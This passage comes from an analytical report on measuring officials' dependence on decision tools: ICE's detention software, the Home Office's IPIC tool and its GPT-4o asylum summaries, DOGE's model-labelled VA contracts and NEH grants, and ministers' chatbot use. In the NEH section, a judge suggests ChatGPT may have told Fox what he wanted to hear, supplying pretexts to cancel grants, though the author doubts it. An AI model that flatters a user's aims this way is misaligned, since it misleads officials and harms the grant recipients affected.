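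Trust may still have played some part elsewhere. The update changed the scores for risk of absconding as well as the recommendations, and an officer who saw a higher score may have believed it. Hausman could not separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. To do so, a researcher could look at people whose scores would have been the same under both versions but whose recommendation changed. A drop in releases among them would be hard to attribute to new information about their risk.

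Both explanations count as dependence. But as in Poland and Kentucky, training officers to question the scores would help only if they trust the scores too much.

### Officers' influence on the tool

Officers also influenced the tool. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of it. The Obama administration had hoped the tool would encourage officers to detain fewer people. Officers objected, particularly when it rated someone as a low danger, and ICE repeatedly changed the scoring to reduce their objections.

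The clearest evidence is a memo that ICE headquarters sent to its field offices in January 2014. Headquarters announced changes to bring the tool's recommendations closer to the decisions officers were making, and said supervisors should need to override the tool less often as a result. One change gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low danger rating.

Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged how well the tool worked partly by how often officers overrode it. Poland's labour ministry also treated a low override rate as a sign of quality, but ICE went further and edited the tool to lower the rate. Such edits can make the rate useless as a measure of dependence. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people and officers detain 30 of them anyway. If the agency rewrites the scoring so that the tool recommends detention for those 30, the override rate falls from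 30% to zero, even though the officers' decisions haven't changed. An auditor might wrongly conclude that officers had begun to follow the tool's advice.

Override rates fell over these years, especially for cases with a high danger rating. Officers disagreed with the version of the tool that ICE used around 2013 in 33% of cases with a low danger rating and 18% of cases with a high one. With the version used from 2015 to 2016, they disagreed in 20% and 2% of those cases. Part of the decline may have come from officers growing used to the tool rather than from the edits.

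Politics seems to have affected the rate too. As the 2016 presidential election approached, officers' overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the tool stayed the same. The day after the officers' union endorsed Trump on 26 September, disagreement in cases with a low danger rating reached 44%, and the following day it reached 53%, compared with an average of 26% that autumn. Two days are weak evidence for the effect of an endorsement, particularly as such cases averaged only about 115 a day. But the longer rise shows that an override rate can change a great deal even when the advice does not.

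Koulish and Evans argue that officers' objections also led to the June 2017 edit. The timing fits, since overrides in New York rose all spring and dropped once the tool stopped recommending release. But the evidence is weaker than for 2014, because no memo connects the objections to the edit. The department cited the executive order as its reason for the edit, and the new government's policies could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

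### Using an edit to measure dependence

Each time an agency updates a tool, it can measure how much its officials' decisions depend on the tool's output. To do so, it needs a record of when the version changed, what the tool recommended and what officials decided. It can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same cases to identify the people for whom the two versions give different recommendations.

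For example, the two versions of the software might give different recommendations for 100 people a month and the same recommendations for another 900. Officials might release 40 of the 100 before the edit and 10 of a similar 100 afterwards. If the release rate among the other 900 stays the same, the edit probably changed about 30 decisions a month. If releases fall just as steeply among the 900, something other than the edit is probably responsible.

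This method works best when the agency changes one thing at a time and issues no new instructions on the same day. ICE's update both removed the release recommendation and introduced new scores, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the fall.

The result can also show how much power the tool's editors have. At the roughly 330,000 cases a year in Koulish and Calvo's study, a fall of five percentage points would mean about 16,000 fewer releases annually. ICE achieved the fall without asking Congress to change the law, and the public learned of the edit only when Reuters reported it in 2018. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

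### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal-aid organisation, sued ICE, alleging that its New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required a separate decision about each person. Their evidence included Hausman's declaration. Hausman had until recently been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, but the figures came from ICE's own records.

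ICE denied that the policy existed. Its lawyers pointed out that the tool was leaving more decisions to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often, which might suggest that humans were exercising judgement. They also said that most of the people the office arrested had convictions or pending charges.

In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded that more referrals and more overrides explained the steep rise in detention. He also found that ICE had not shown that the people it arrested had suddenly become more dangerous. ICE did not claim that a blanket policy would have been lawful. Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and he ordered the office to stop applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

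The order seems to have changed little at first. An ICE official testified later that year that the office had made no substantive changes in response, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an account from the plaintiffs' side. The office was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the office to complete a worksheet for each person and regularly send the plaintiffs' lawyers data on the tool's recommendations and the final decisions. The office also had to tell its officers that release was always an option for the people the settlement covered, and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". But the tool still could not recommend release,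 and ICE remained free to edit it further.

From March 2022 to February 2025, the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in another 0.4%, Newsday reports. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE had broken the settlement. He ordered it to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

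Reminding officers that they could release people evidently did not lead them to do so. That could mean they still depended on a tool that never recommended release, or that the office would have detained nearly everyone whatever the tool recommended. Restoring "release" as a possible recommendation and counting how many people officers then released would have helped to settle the question. The effect might have been small, because figures from early 2017 show that the New York office was already rejecting most of the tool's recommendations to release.

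## The UK Home Office: recommended enforcement actions and summarised asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two kinds of software in its immigration work. One recommends the next enforcement step against a person, which a caseworker accepts or rejects. The ministry already has the data to calculate how often caseworkers accept these recommendations, but no acceptance rate is public. The other kind uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews and country policy. Because it makes no recommendations, it has no acceptance rate, and its influence is much harder to detect.

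### Accepting and rejecting on screen

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches its records for people who meet certain conditions, known as business rules, and recommends an action for each person. It doesn't use machine learning. Privacy International, a London campaign group, worked out what the tool does from documents that it and others obtained through information requests. Its August 2025 complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, lists uses that include preparing people for removal from the country, detaining them when they report to an immigration centre, and passing their details to other public bodies, which might charge them for hospital treatment or stop their benefits.

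A manager first filters the recommendations, for example by nationality or age, and assigns them to a group of caseworkers. A caseworker who opens a recommendation sees tabs on the person's documents, family, vulnerabilities and any barriers to removal. According to the Home Office's manual for removal cases, *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC)* (2023), staff should also check the ministry's main case records before they decide.

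| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the screen | Click "Accept", then "Submit" to confirm that the main case record is up to date | Click "Reject", tick one or more reasons, explain them in writing, then click "Confirm" |
| Time allowed to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International describes the box for the written explanation as optional, although the manual lists the explanation as a step. Either way, officials are required to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation.

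This makes acceptance more likely whether the recommendation is good or bad. Suppose a caseworker gets 100 recommendations and thinks 20 of them are wrong. If rejecting were as easy as accepting, she would accept 80. If the form deters her from rejecting a quarter of those 20, she accepts 85. Now suppose the rules get worse and she thinks 40 are wrong. She accepts 70 instead of 60, so the form adds ten acceptances rather than five. The form therefore adds more acceptances as the advice gets worse, and all of them are of recommendations she thought were wrong.

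Privacy International also objects that staff get longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than to change an acceptance to a rejection. This objection seems weaker, since the manual says staff should already have updated the main case record when they accept, and the case may need to move on.

The Home Office has a good reason to ask staff why they reject a recommendation. According to the manual, their explanations help to find faults in the rules and the data. The ministry could also learn about recommendations that staff wrongly accept if it asked staff to explain some of their acceptances in a sentence.

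It is hard to say how strong the effect is. Polish clerks, who also had to justify changes, made very few, but Kentucky's judges often rejected recommendations even though they had to give a reason. At the Home Office, the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation may be smaller than it looks on screen, because accepting one can create other work. For instance, a caseworker who agrees that someone should report to the authorities digitally still has to set that person up on another system.

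### The missing acceptance rate

During a dispute over releasing documents about IPIC, the Home Office described how staff handle the tool's recommendations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, also rules on information requests. Its *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the ministry as saying that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ministry added that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action by itself, because staff must still enter the step in the main casework system.

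The regulator accepted this description when deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret. It did not test how carefully staff review cases. Staff who consider every recommendation could accept 50% of them or 99.9%.

The lack of targets removes one source of pressure, but there may be others. For cases that the ministry might share with other public bodies, it tells managers in its training materials to inform the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International could not find out how many rejections the ministry considers too many. The instruction may be sensible, since a run of rejections could reveal a faulty rule. But the complaint mentions no similar instruction about runs of acceptances, which could hide a faulty rule. The ministry also risks rewriting the rules to reduce rejections, as ICE did with its tool.

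The closest thing to a published acceptance rate comes from the Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot. Privacy International's complaint quotes the evaluation as referring to an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, but gives no figure. The tool may have found more suitable cases than staff had found by hand, or the form may have discouraged rejections. The evaluation also recommended changing the list of rejection reasons because staff chose "not listed" too often. Staff may have had good reasons that the designers had not thought of, or they may have picked the quickest option.

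The Home Office could easily calculate the rate. The manual describes a reports page that counts accepted, rejected and postponed recommendations under each rule. Staff can also download a spreadsheet showing who made each decision, when, and which reasons they ticked. The Home Office could use these records to check whether some caseworkers accept nearly everything while colleagues with similar cases reject a third. This comparison would not measure dependence, but it would show which caseworkers' decisions to examine more closely.

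Staff do reject some recommendations. The complaint cites files on one law firm's clients, in which staff rejected recommendations in clear-cut cases, such as when a person lacked a travel document. Privacy International takes this as a sign of superficial review. The evidence for that is weak, because one firm's clients are unlikely to be typical and an obvious obstacle is a good reason to reject a recommendation. How caseworkers handle borderline cases is unknown.

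An acceptance rate would also leave out everyone the tool does not select. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC's role is limited to suggesting which cases a caseworker should prioritise, but being selected can matter a great deal. For example, the tool might recommend 500 of 10,000 people who could all face the same enforcement step. Even if caseworkers reject half of the recommendations, the other 250 people may face a step that nobody would have got round to without the tool, while the 9,500 it did not recommend are left alone for now. The 50% rejection rate would make caseworkers seem independent, even though the choice of whom to pursue depended heavily on the tool's rules.

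### The complaint to the regulator

The campaign group Privacy International asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in IPIC, or at least to bring the tool within the law. It argues that caseworkers' review is too superficial to count as meaningful human involvement under data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. In March 2026, Privacy International's page on the case, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), still listed no ruling.

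The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the GPS tracking of migrants, most of whom had criminal convictions. The tool could recommend keeping a person's ankle tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking. The Home Office carried out 1,768 regular reviews over 12 weeks in 2023, when it says it used the tool in every case. It ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%).

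This resembles ICE's software after it stopped recommending release, but the evidence is much weaker. British law requires tracking for people who face deportation unless it would be impractical or breach their human rights, so few reviews might have ended tracking even without the tool. The complaint gives no figure from before the tool was introduced in November 2022. The ministry says it dropped the tool in August 2023, which Privacy International disputes.

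### Summaries and missing facts

For asylum claims, the Home Office uses two tools that summarise text. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chatbot that answers officials' questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarising the ministry's policy notes. Both use GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) by Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation. All asylum decision-makers got APS from July 2025, and ACS followed from April 2026.

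Neither tool produces a recommendation on whether to grant asylum, so an official has nothing to accept or reject. The tools can still influence the decision through what they leave out. Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her interview that the police came to her brother's house looking for her after she fled. The summary accurately describes her arrest and escape but omits the visit. When judging whether she would be in danger if she went back, the official concludes that the police have lost interest in her and refuses the claim.

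An override rate therefore cannot detect the omission, and counting the errors that officials report is not much better. Suppose 90 out of 1,000 summaries omit something important, and officials notice and report 60 of these when they check the transcripts. If they later trust the summaries more and read the transcripts less carefully, they might notice only 20. Reported errors would fall by two-thirds, which would look like an improvement in the tool, but missed omissions would rise from 30 to 70.

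The policy chatbot can cause a similar problem. An official who asks whether the police in a country protect people from gangs may get an accurate answer but never see the next paragraph of the policy note, which explains that the police do not protect journalists. The Home Office says officials need to open the full note, and this would solve the problem if they read it properly.

Illingworth points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. The people most likely to notice a fact missing from the summary therefore cannot check it.

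### What the pilot measured

The government tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in April 2025 in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*.

| | Interview summaries | Policy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
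| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |

The ministry chose the offices because they were available, and the officials recorded their own times. The evaluation does not mention assigning people to the groups at random, so differences between the officials might explain some of the time saved.

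The 23-minute saving cut review time by 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Officials may have read faster because they knew what to look for, or they may have read less of the transcript. Some of the officials interviewed said they saved very little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. If officials who checked the summary against the transcript saved the least time, part of the average saving may have come from others checking less, which would make it a sign of dependence as well as efficiency.

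The Home Office concluded that the summaries had no effect on the quality of decisions, after reviewers checked a sample from each group and found similar shares of decisions to be sound. The evaluation gives neither the sample sizes nor the shares, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the check could have missed. In June 2026, the ICO's ruling *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the ministry to withhold further information that someone had requested about the evaluation.

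Even if decisions were equally good with and without the tool, they could still depend on it, because changes for the better and for the worse could cancel out, much as the shifts in bail decisions did in Dane County.

The evaluators interviewed officials to find out whether they relied on the summaries too much. None of the 11 interviewees thought that a summary had influenced their decisions. Such answers are poor evidence, since the Italian and German professionals' accounts of their own reliance on AI did not match their choices. An official who never learned about the police visit to the brother's house also could not know whether its omission had affected their decision.

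Specialists also checked every summary before an official saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants, but it also removed the cases that could have shown whether officials notice a bad summary. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how officials behave when nobody has checked the summaries first.

Critics also often quote the finding that 23% of officials were not fully confident in the summaries they used. The survey had 26 responses from 60 participants, so that is about six people. A lack of full confidence might even be good if it makes officials check the transcript. Perhaps more worrying, only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Two people (5%) lacked confidence in the policy chatbot's accuracy.

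The evaluation drew cautious conclusions from such small pilots. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages, and then evaluating them again on a larger scale.

### Checks after the rollout

Open Rights Group spent six months trying to find out what had happened since. Two members of parliament put eleven written questions to ministers for the group, which also used two ministerial letters and six replies to information requests. It reports that the Home Office now uses the tools in every asylum decision, and that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Those checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had.

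The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the ministry to suspend both tools, so it had a motive to present the answers in the worst light. But its findings rest largely on what the Home Office told it. Some of its wording seems to go further than the evidence. Giving every official a tool does not mean they all use it in every case, and in the pilot only 54% of those surveyed about the policy chatbot wanted to keep using it. The group also says the summaries have no quality assurance, although it reports that experts checked some of them. The group probably means that nobody routinely checks a summary before an official uses it.

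Illingworth reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and that 45 of them (22%) failed. These may or may not be the same sample as the 0.3%. If the ministry chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 9%. But the experts may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot, and the ministry has not published the form they used.

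Even at the pilot's lower error rate, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be inaccurate or incomplete, and experts would check only three of the 1,000. Checking a small sample is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate, but it leaves officials to catch nearly all of the errors.

In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that both tools had gone through user testing and a pilot evaluation, and that all caseworkers had comprehensive training on the policy chatbot before its launch. He said the summarising tool was "not yet fully operational". The ministry logs every question officials ask and has an email inbox for reporting problems. Another written answer on Parallel Parliament says that the Cabinet Office reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods.

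Officials can report to the inbox only the errors they notice. The log could be more useful for measuring dependence on the chatbot, especially if the ministry also recorded whether officials opened the full policy note after getting an answer. An official who regularly decided claims without opening the notes would clearly be relying on the chatbot's version of them.

The ministry's main defence is that officials still make the decisions. A spokesperson said in October 2026 that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department had already promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Parallel Parliament records a similar assurance that officials cannot decide a claim with the summary alone. The full transcript remains available to them, but a rule against relying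 on the summary alone does not establish whether they read enough of the transcript to notice an omission.

The borders inspectorate, an independent watchdog, may look into this. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year. The inspectorate had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

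### The same claims with and without a summary

The Home Office has not published a comparison of decisions on the same claims with and without a summary. The pilot compared different claims decided by different officials, so it could not show whether a summary changed the decision on any claim.

The ministry could run such a test on claims it has already decided. It would give each transcript to several officials who did not know the outcome. Some would get only the transcript, while others would also get the tool's uncorrected summary. All would have the usual amount of time.

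Two officials can disagree about a claim even when they have read the same papers, so the test would need to measure ordinary disagreement too. Suppose two officials who both work without a summary disagree on 15 of 100 claims. If an official with a summary and an official without one disagree on 22, the extra seven disagreements suggest that the summaries are changing decisions. Researchers could then check what the summaries left out in the claims where the officials disagreed, and whether the officials who had summaries decided better or worse.

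Nearly every official now has access to the tools, so the ministry can no longer compare ordinary casework in offices with and without them. It could still run a test on old claims, which would put no applicant at risk.

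## US federal spending cuts: contracts and grants labelled by language models

In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut federal spending, used language models to label contracts and grants for cancellation. They did this at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, and at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives and museum projects. DOGE wanted to make cuts at both agencies before it ran a model, so the labels may have changed what it cut or only supplied a reason for the cuts. The evidence is much better for the NEH. DOGE also cancelled about nine in ten of the NEH grants that had no label, so the model probably changed few outcomes there.

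### Changing a choice or justifying it

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 contracts and officials cancel 90 of the 100. If they cancel only 9 of the other 900, the flags may well have influenced them. But if they cancel 810 of the 900, the cancellation rate is 90% in both groups, so the flags can't have had much influence.

Even the first pattern could arise if officials agreed with the model without depending on it, so it helps to know what they did when somebody showed them that a flag was wrong. If they then kept the contract, the flag was probably why they had wanted to cancel it, whereas cancelling it anyway suggests they had another reason. It also helps to know when they made each choice, since a model can't have caused a choice they made before running it.

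### The "munchable" contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, started work for DOGE at the VA on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of his script the next day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom, interviewed Lavingia and obtained the script and the list of contracts it flagged.

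The script gave an older OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or the first few pages. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In a second pass, it labelled the contract as "munchable" or not, "munchable" being Lavingia's word for a contract that the department could cancel. In the prompt, Lavingia told the model to flag anything that did not directly support patient care. He also listed services that the department's own staff could supposedly take over, and work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). But ProPublica, which analysed the prompt, points out that he did not tell the model how the department works or define "DEI".

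The model made some bad mistakes. It flagged internet service for the department's offices as too remote from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. It had entered "not found" for every detail of that contract, and flagged it for lack of evidence of a link to patient care. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

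These errors show that the model did the task badly, but they don't show how many of the errors affected a decision. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values.

DOGE staff also seem to have adjusted the prompt to get the results they wanted. Every clarification to the prompt that ProPublica traced to an earlier mistake was made because the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that the script was not "aggressive enough". ICE likewise rewrote its detention software to fit its officers' decisions.

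### Two thousand flags and six hundred cancellations

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of these that the script had flagged.

That overlap is very little help in judging how much the script influenced the cancellations. If the script covered all of the department's 76,000 or so contracts, a list of 2,000 chosen at random would have included about 16 of the 600. But two dozen is only a minimum, because the department had not published a full list of its cancellations. The true overlap could be anything up to nearly 600. The figures are therefore consistent both with a tool that hardly mattered and with one that picked out almost every cancelled contract. At least 1,400 flagged contracts must still have been in place in June, though officials may not have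 reached all of them yet.

Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, said the department cancels a contract only after multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia also said no contract ended "without human review". He said he gave employees a list with the contracts labelled munchable at the top and the rest below. If the reviewers had time for only part of the list, its order would have determined which contracts they considered, much as the Home Office's tool selects cases for enforcement.

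Some employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited such justifications to 255 characters. Those demands came before Lavingia's analysis, so DOGE was already rushing cancellations without his script, and some of the 600 contracts may have ended that way.

Reviewers may also have had their own reasons to cancel a flagged contract. Kasperowicz said the department typically ends contracts for services it can perform itself, which was also one of the criteria in the model's prompt. To find out whether the flags changed reviewers' decisions, researchers would need the full list of cancellations, with dates and the reviewers' notes. Lawmakers asked for details, but ProPublica reports that three of them accused the administration of continuing to "stonewall".

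### One question about 1,162 grants

The NEH cuts are much better documented because scholarly associations and writers sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described the cuts in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. In the first days of April 2025, the agency's grant recipients received more than 1,400 termination notices. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had chosen which grants to terminate. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year.

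NEH staff had already reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and other subjects that Trump's executive orders had targeted. To find more grants to cancel, Fox then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in those that staff had marked "not applicable".

For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters, or about 20 words. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the associations that sued, describes in its published list of court exhibits a spreadsheet in which Fox asked this question about 1,162 grants (ACLS, 2026).

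Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT labelled a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts as DEI, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the words "at all" could explain most of these answers, since almost any project in the humanities has some link to culture or identity. ChatGPT also answered no for some projects, including one for veterans and others in West Texas to discuss literature about war.

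Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he also marked as involving DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged as a DEI risk. Some of the labels would therefore have existed without ChatGPT.

### The grants without a label

McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and cancelled. In total, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and kept about 40. The table subtracts the labelled grants from these totals to show what happened to the others. It assumes that DOGE kept no labelled grant, because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list.

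| | Cancelled | Kept | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not labelled as DEI | about 420 | about 40 | about 91% |

Only about one in eleven grants without the label survived (second row), so the first row alone makes the label look more decisive than it was. So does the known override rate, which was zero. McMahon notes that neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant.

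If DOGE had cancelled the labelled grants at the same 91% rate, about 90 more would have survived. This is a rough estimate of the labels' effect. ChatGPT's share of that effect is smaller, because some labels came from staff. The surviving grants were also unusual. Many were for editing historical papers, such as those of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, so they may not be a good guide to how DOGE would have treated the labelled grants.

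The acting chairman of the NEH, Michael McDonald, tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this recommendation. If a link to DEI had been their only reason for cancelling these grants, they would probably have checked whether McDonald was right. Their refusal suggests that they wanted to cancel the grants anyway, although they may have believed ChatGPT over McDonald.

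### A clean slate

The order of events also suggests that the wish to cancel grants came first. Before Fox and Cavanaugh met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and noted that their remaining $322 million could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate", as far as possible.

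The plaintiffs give a somewhat different account. They say in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that DOGE first selected more than 1,000 grants as DEI, then widened its search to the remaining Biden-era grants. Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, likewise testified that he first thought the review was about DEI, but that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear that it went further.

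If that account is right, ChatGPT's labels may have put hundreds of grants on the list at first, and the wider search then made most of those labels unnecessary. The labels might also have encouraged DOGE to go further, in which case 90 grants would be too low an estimate. But Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate, so he would probably have found them another way if ChatGPT had not flagged them.

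The model had more influence over the reasons that DOGE recorded. Fox's keywords might have matched a project on Native American boarding schools, but probably not the Boston Pops recordings. With ChatGPT, he could attach a reason to such a grant in seconds. DOGE also used the DEI label in public in May 2025, when it posted a list of cancelled NEH grants and said that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

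In the termination notice that McMahon reproduces, the NEH wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The notice did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient would not have known from it that there was a label to contest.

DOGE staff drafted the notices and sent them under McDonald's name. McDonald had given way to DOGE, telling Fox, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and he disagreed with several of its answers when lawyers showed them to him. An auditor who compared the labels with the notices would still have found perfect agreement, and might have wrongly concluded that the head of the agency deferred to a chatbot.

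### What the court held

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She found that DOGE had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising viewpoints it disliked and a perceived association with the Biden administration. She also found that it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, and held that Congress had never given it the power to terminate NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but not to pay out the money immediately.

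The government had tried to distance itself from the labels by arguing that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context in the grant descriptions. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that officials who adopt a model's classifications are responsible for them, even if the discriminatory wording came from the model.

That doesn't settle how much the decisions depended on ChatGPT, because a court has to decide whether officials acted on a forbidden ground, not what they would have done without the model's answer. McMahon writes that DOGE terminated the 1,057 labelled grants on "that basis alone" (their supposed link to DEI). But she also found that DOGE cancelled other grants because they dated from the Biden years. The labelled grants did too, so DOGE could have cancelled them for that reason without ChatGPT.

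### Court records and public registers

Public registers of government algorithms usually contain an agency's own description of a tool, including its purpose and the data it uses. Even a much fuller disclosure can leave out how officials use the results. Lavingia published a version of his script on the code-sharing site GitHub in late March 2025. Contractors read it and wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts. But they could not learn from the code which contracts officials had reviewed, or why officials had cancelled some and kept others.

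An NEH register might not have mentioned ChatGPT, since the head of the agency did not know that Fox was using it. The government first submitted 27 documents to the court, none of which mentioned AI or explained how the grants had been chosen for cancellation. McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents, including emails and successive versions of the spreadsheets. Those documents made it possible to reconstruct the order of events and see which grants DOGE had cancelled without a label.

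The lawyers could also question the people involved under oath. They asked Fox whether he agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873, was related to DEI. He said he did, because it focused on a single race. That suggests he might have labelled it the same way without ChatGPT. But he was answering ten months later, as a defendant, and already knew what ChatGPT had said. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon gave more weight to McDonald's email of 1 April, in which he had told Fox the opposite.

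Court records are also incomplete, because Fox and Cavanaugh sometimes used Signal, a messaging app that automatically deleted their messages. The examples in the ruling don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong, because the plaintiffs and the judge had good reason to pick the most absurd ones.

A researcher could use the exhibits to make a better estimate than the one in the table, because they include both Fox's spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and the list of terminated grants. The researcher could set aside the grants that NEH staff had flagged, then compare how often DOGE cancelled the rest when ChatGPT's answer was yes and when it was no.

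## Ministers and policy staff: chatbots in briefing, drafting and forming views

Many ministers and policy staff use chatbots for research, drafting and ideas. In a survey published in April 2026, six in ten US federal policymakers and senior staff said they used AI at least once a day. There is much less evidence about whether chatbots' answers change policy. The lawsuit over the humanities grants produced a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and a list of the grants officials then cancelled. For ministers, the public evidence consists of a few released prompts, a photograph taken on a train and some interviews.

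### What ministers have disclosed

In March 2025 the British government released the seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT in his official role, after New Scientist requested them under freedom of information law. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, Kyle asked which podcasts would help him reach the widest audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses had been slow to adopt AI. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*, reports that ChatGPT replied with a list of 10 barriers.

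Only the question about businesses was close to policymaking. Even if a later government plan had covered the same 10 barriers, Kyle's officials might have listed them anyway. To show that the answer made a difference, someone would need to know what Kyle and his advisers thought before he asked.

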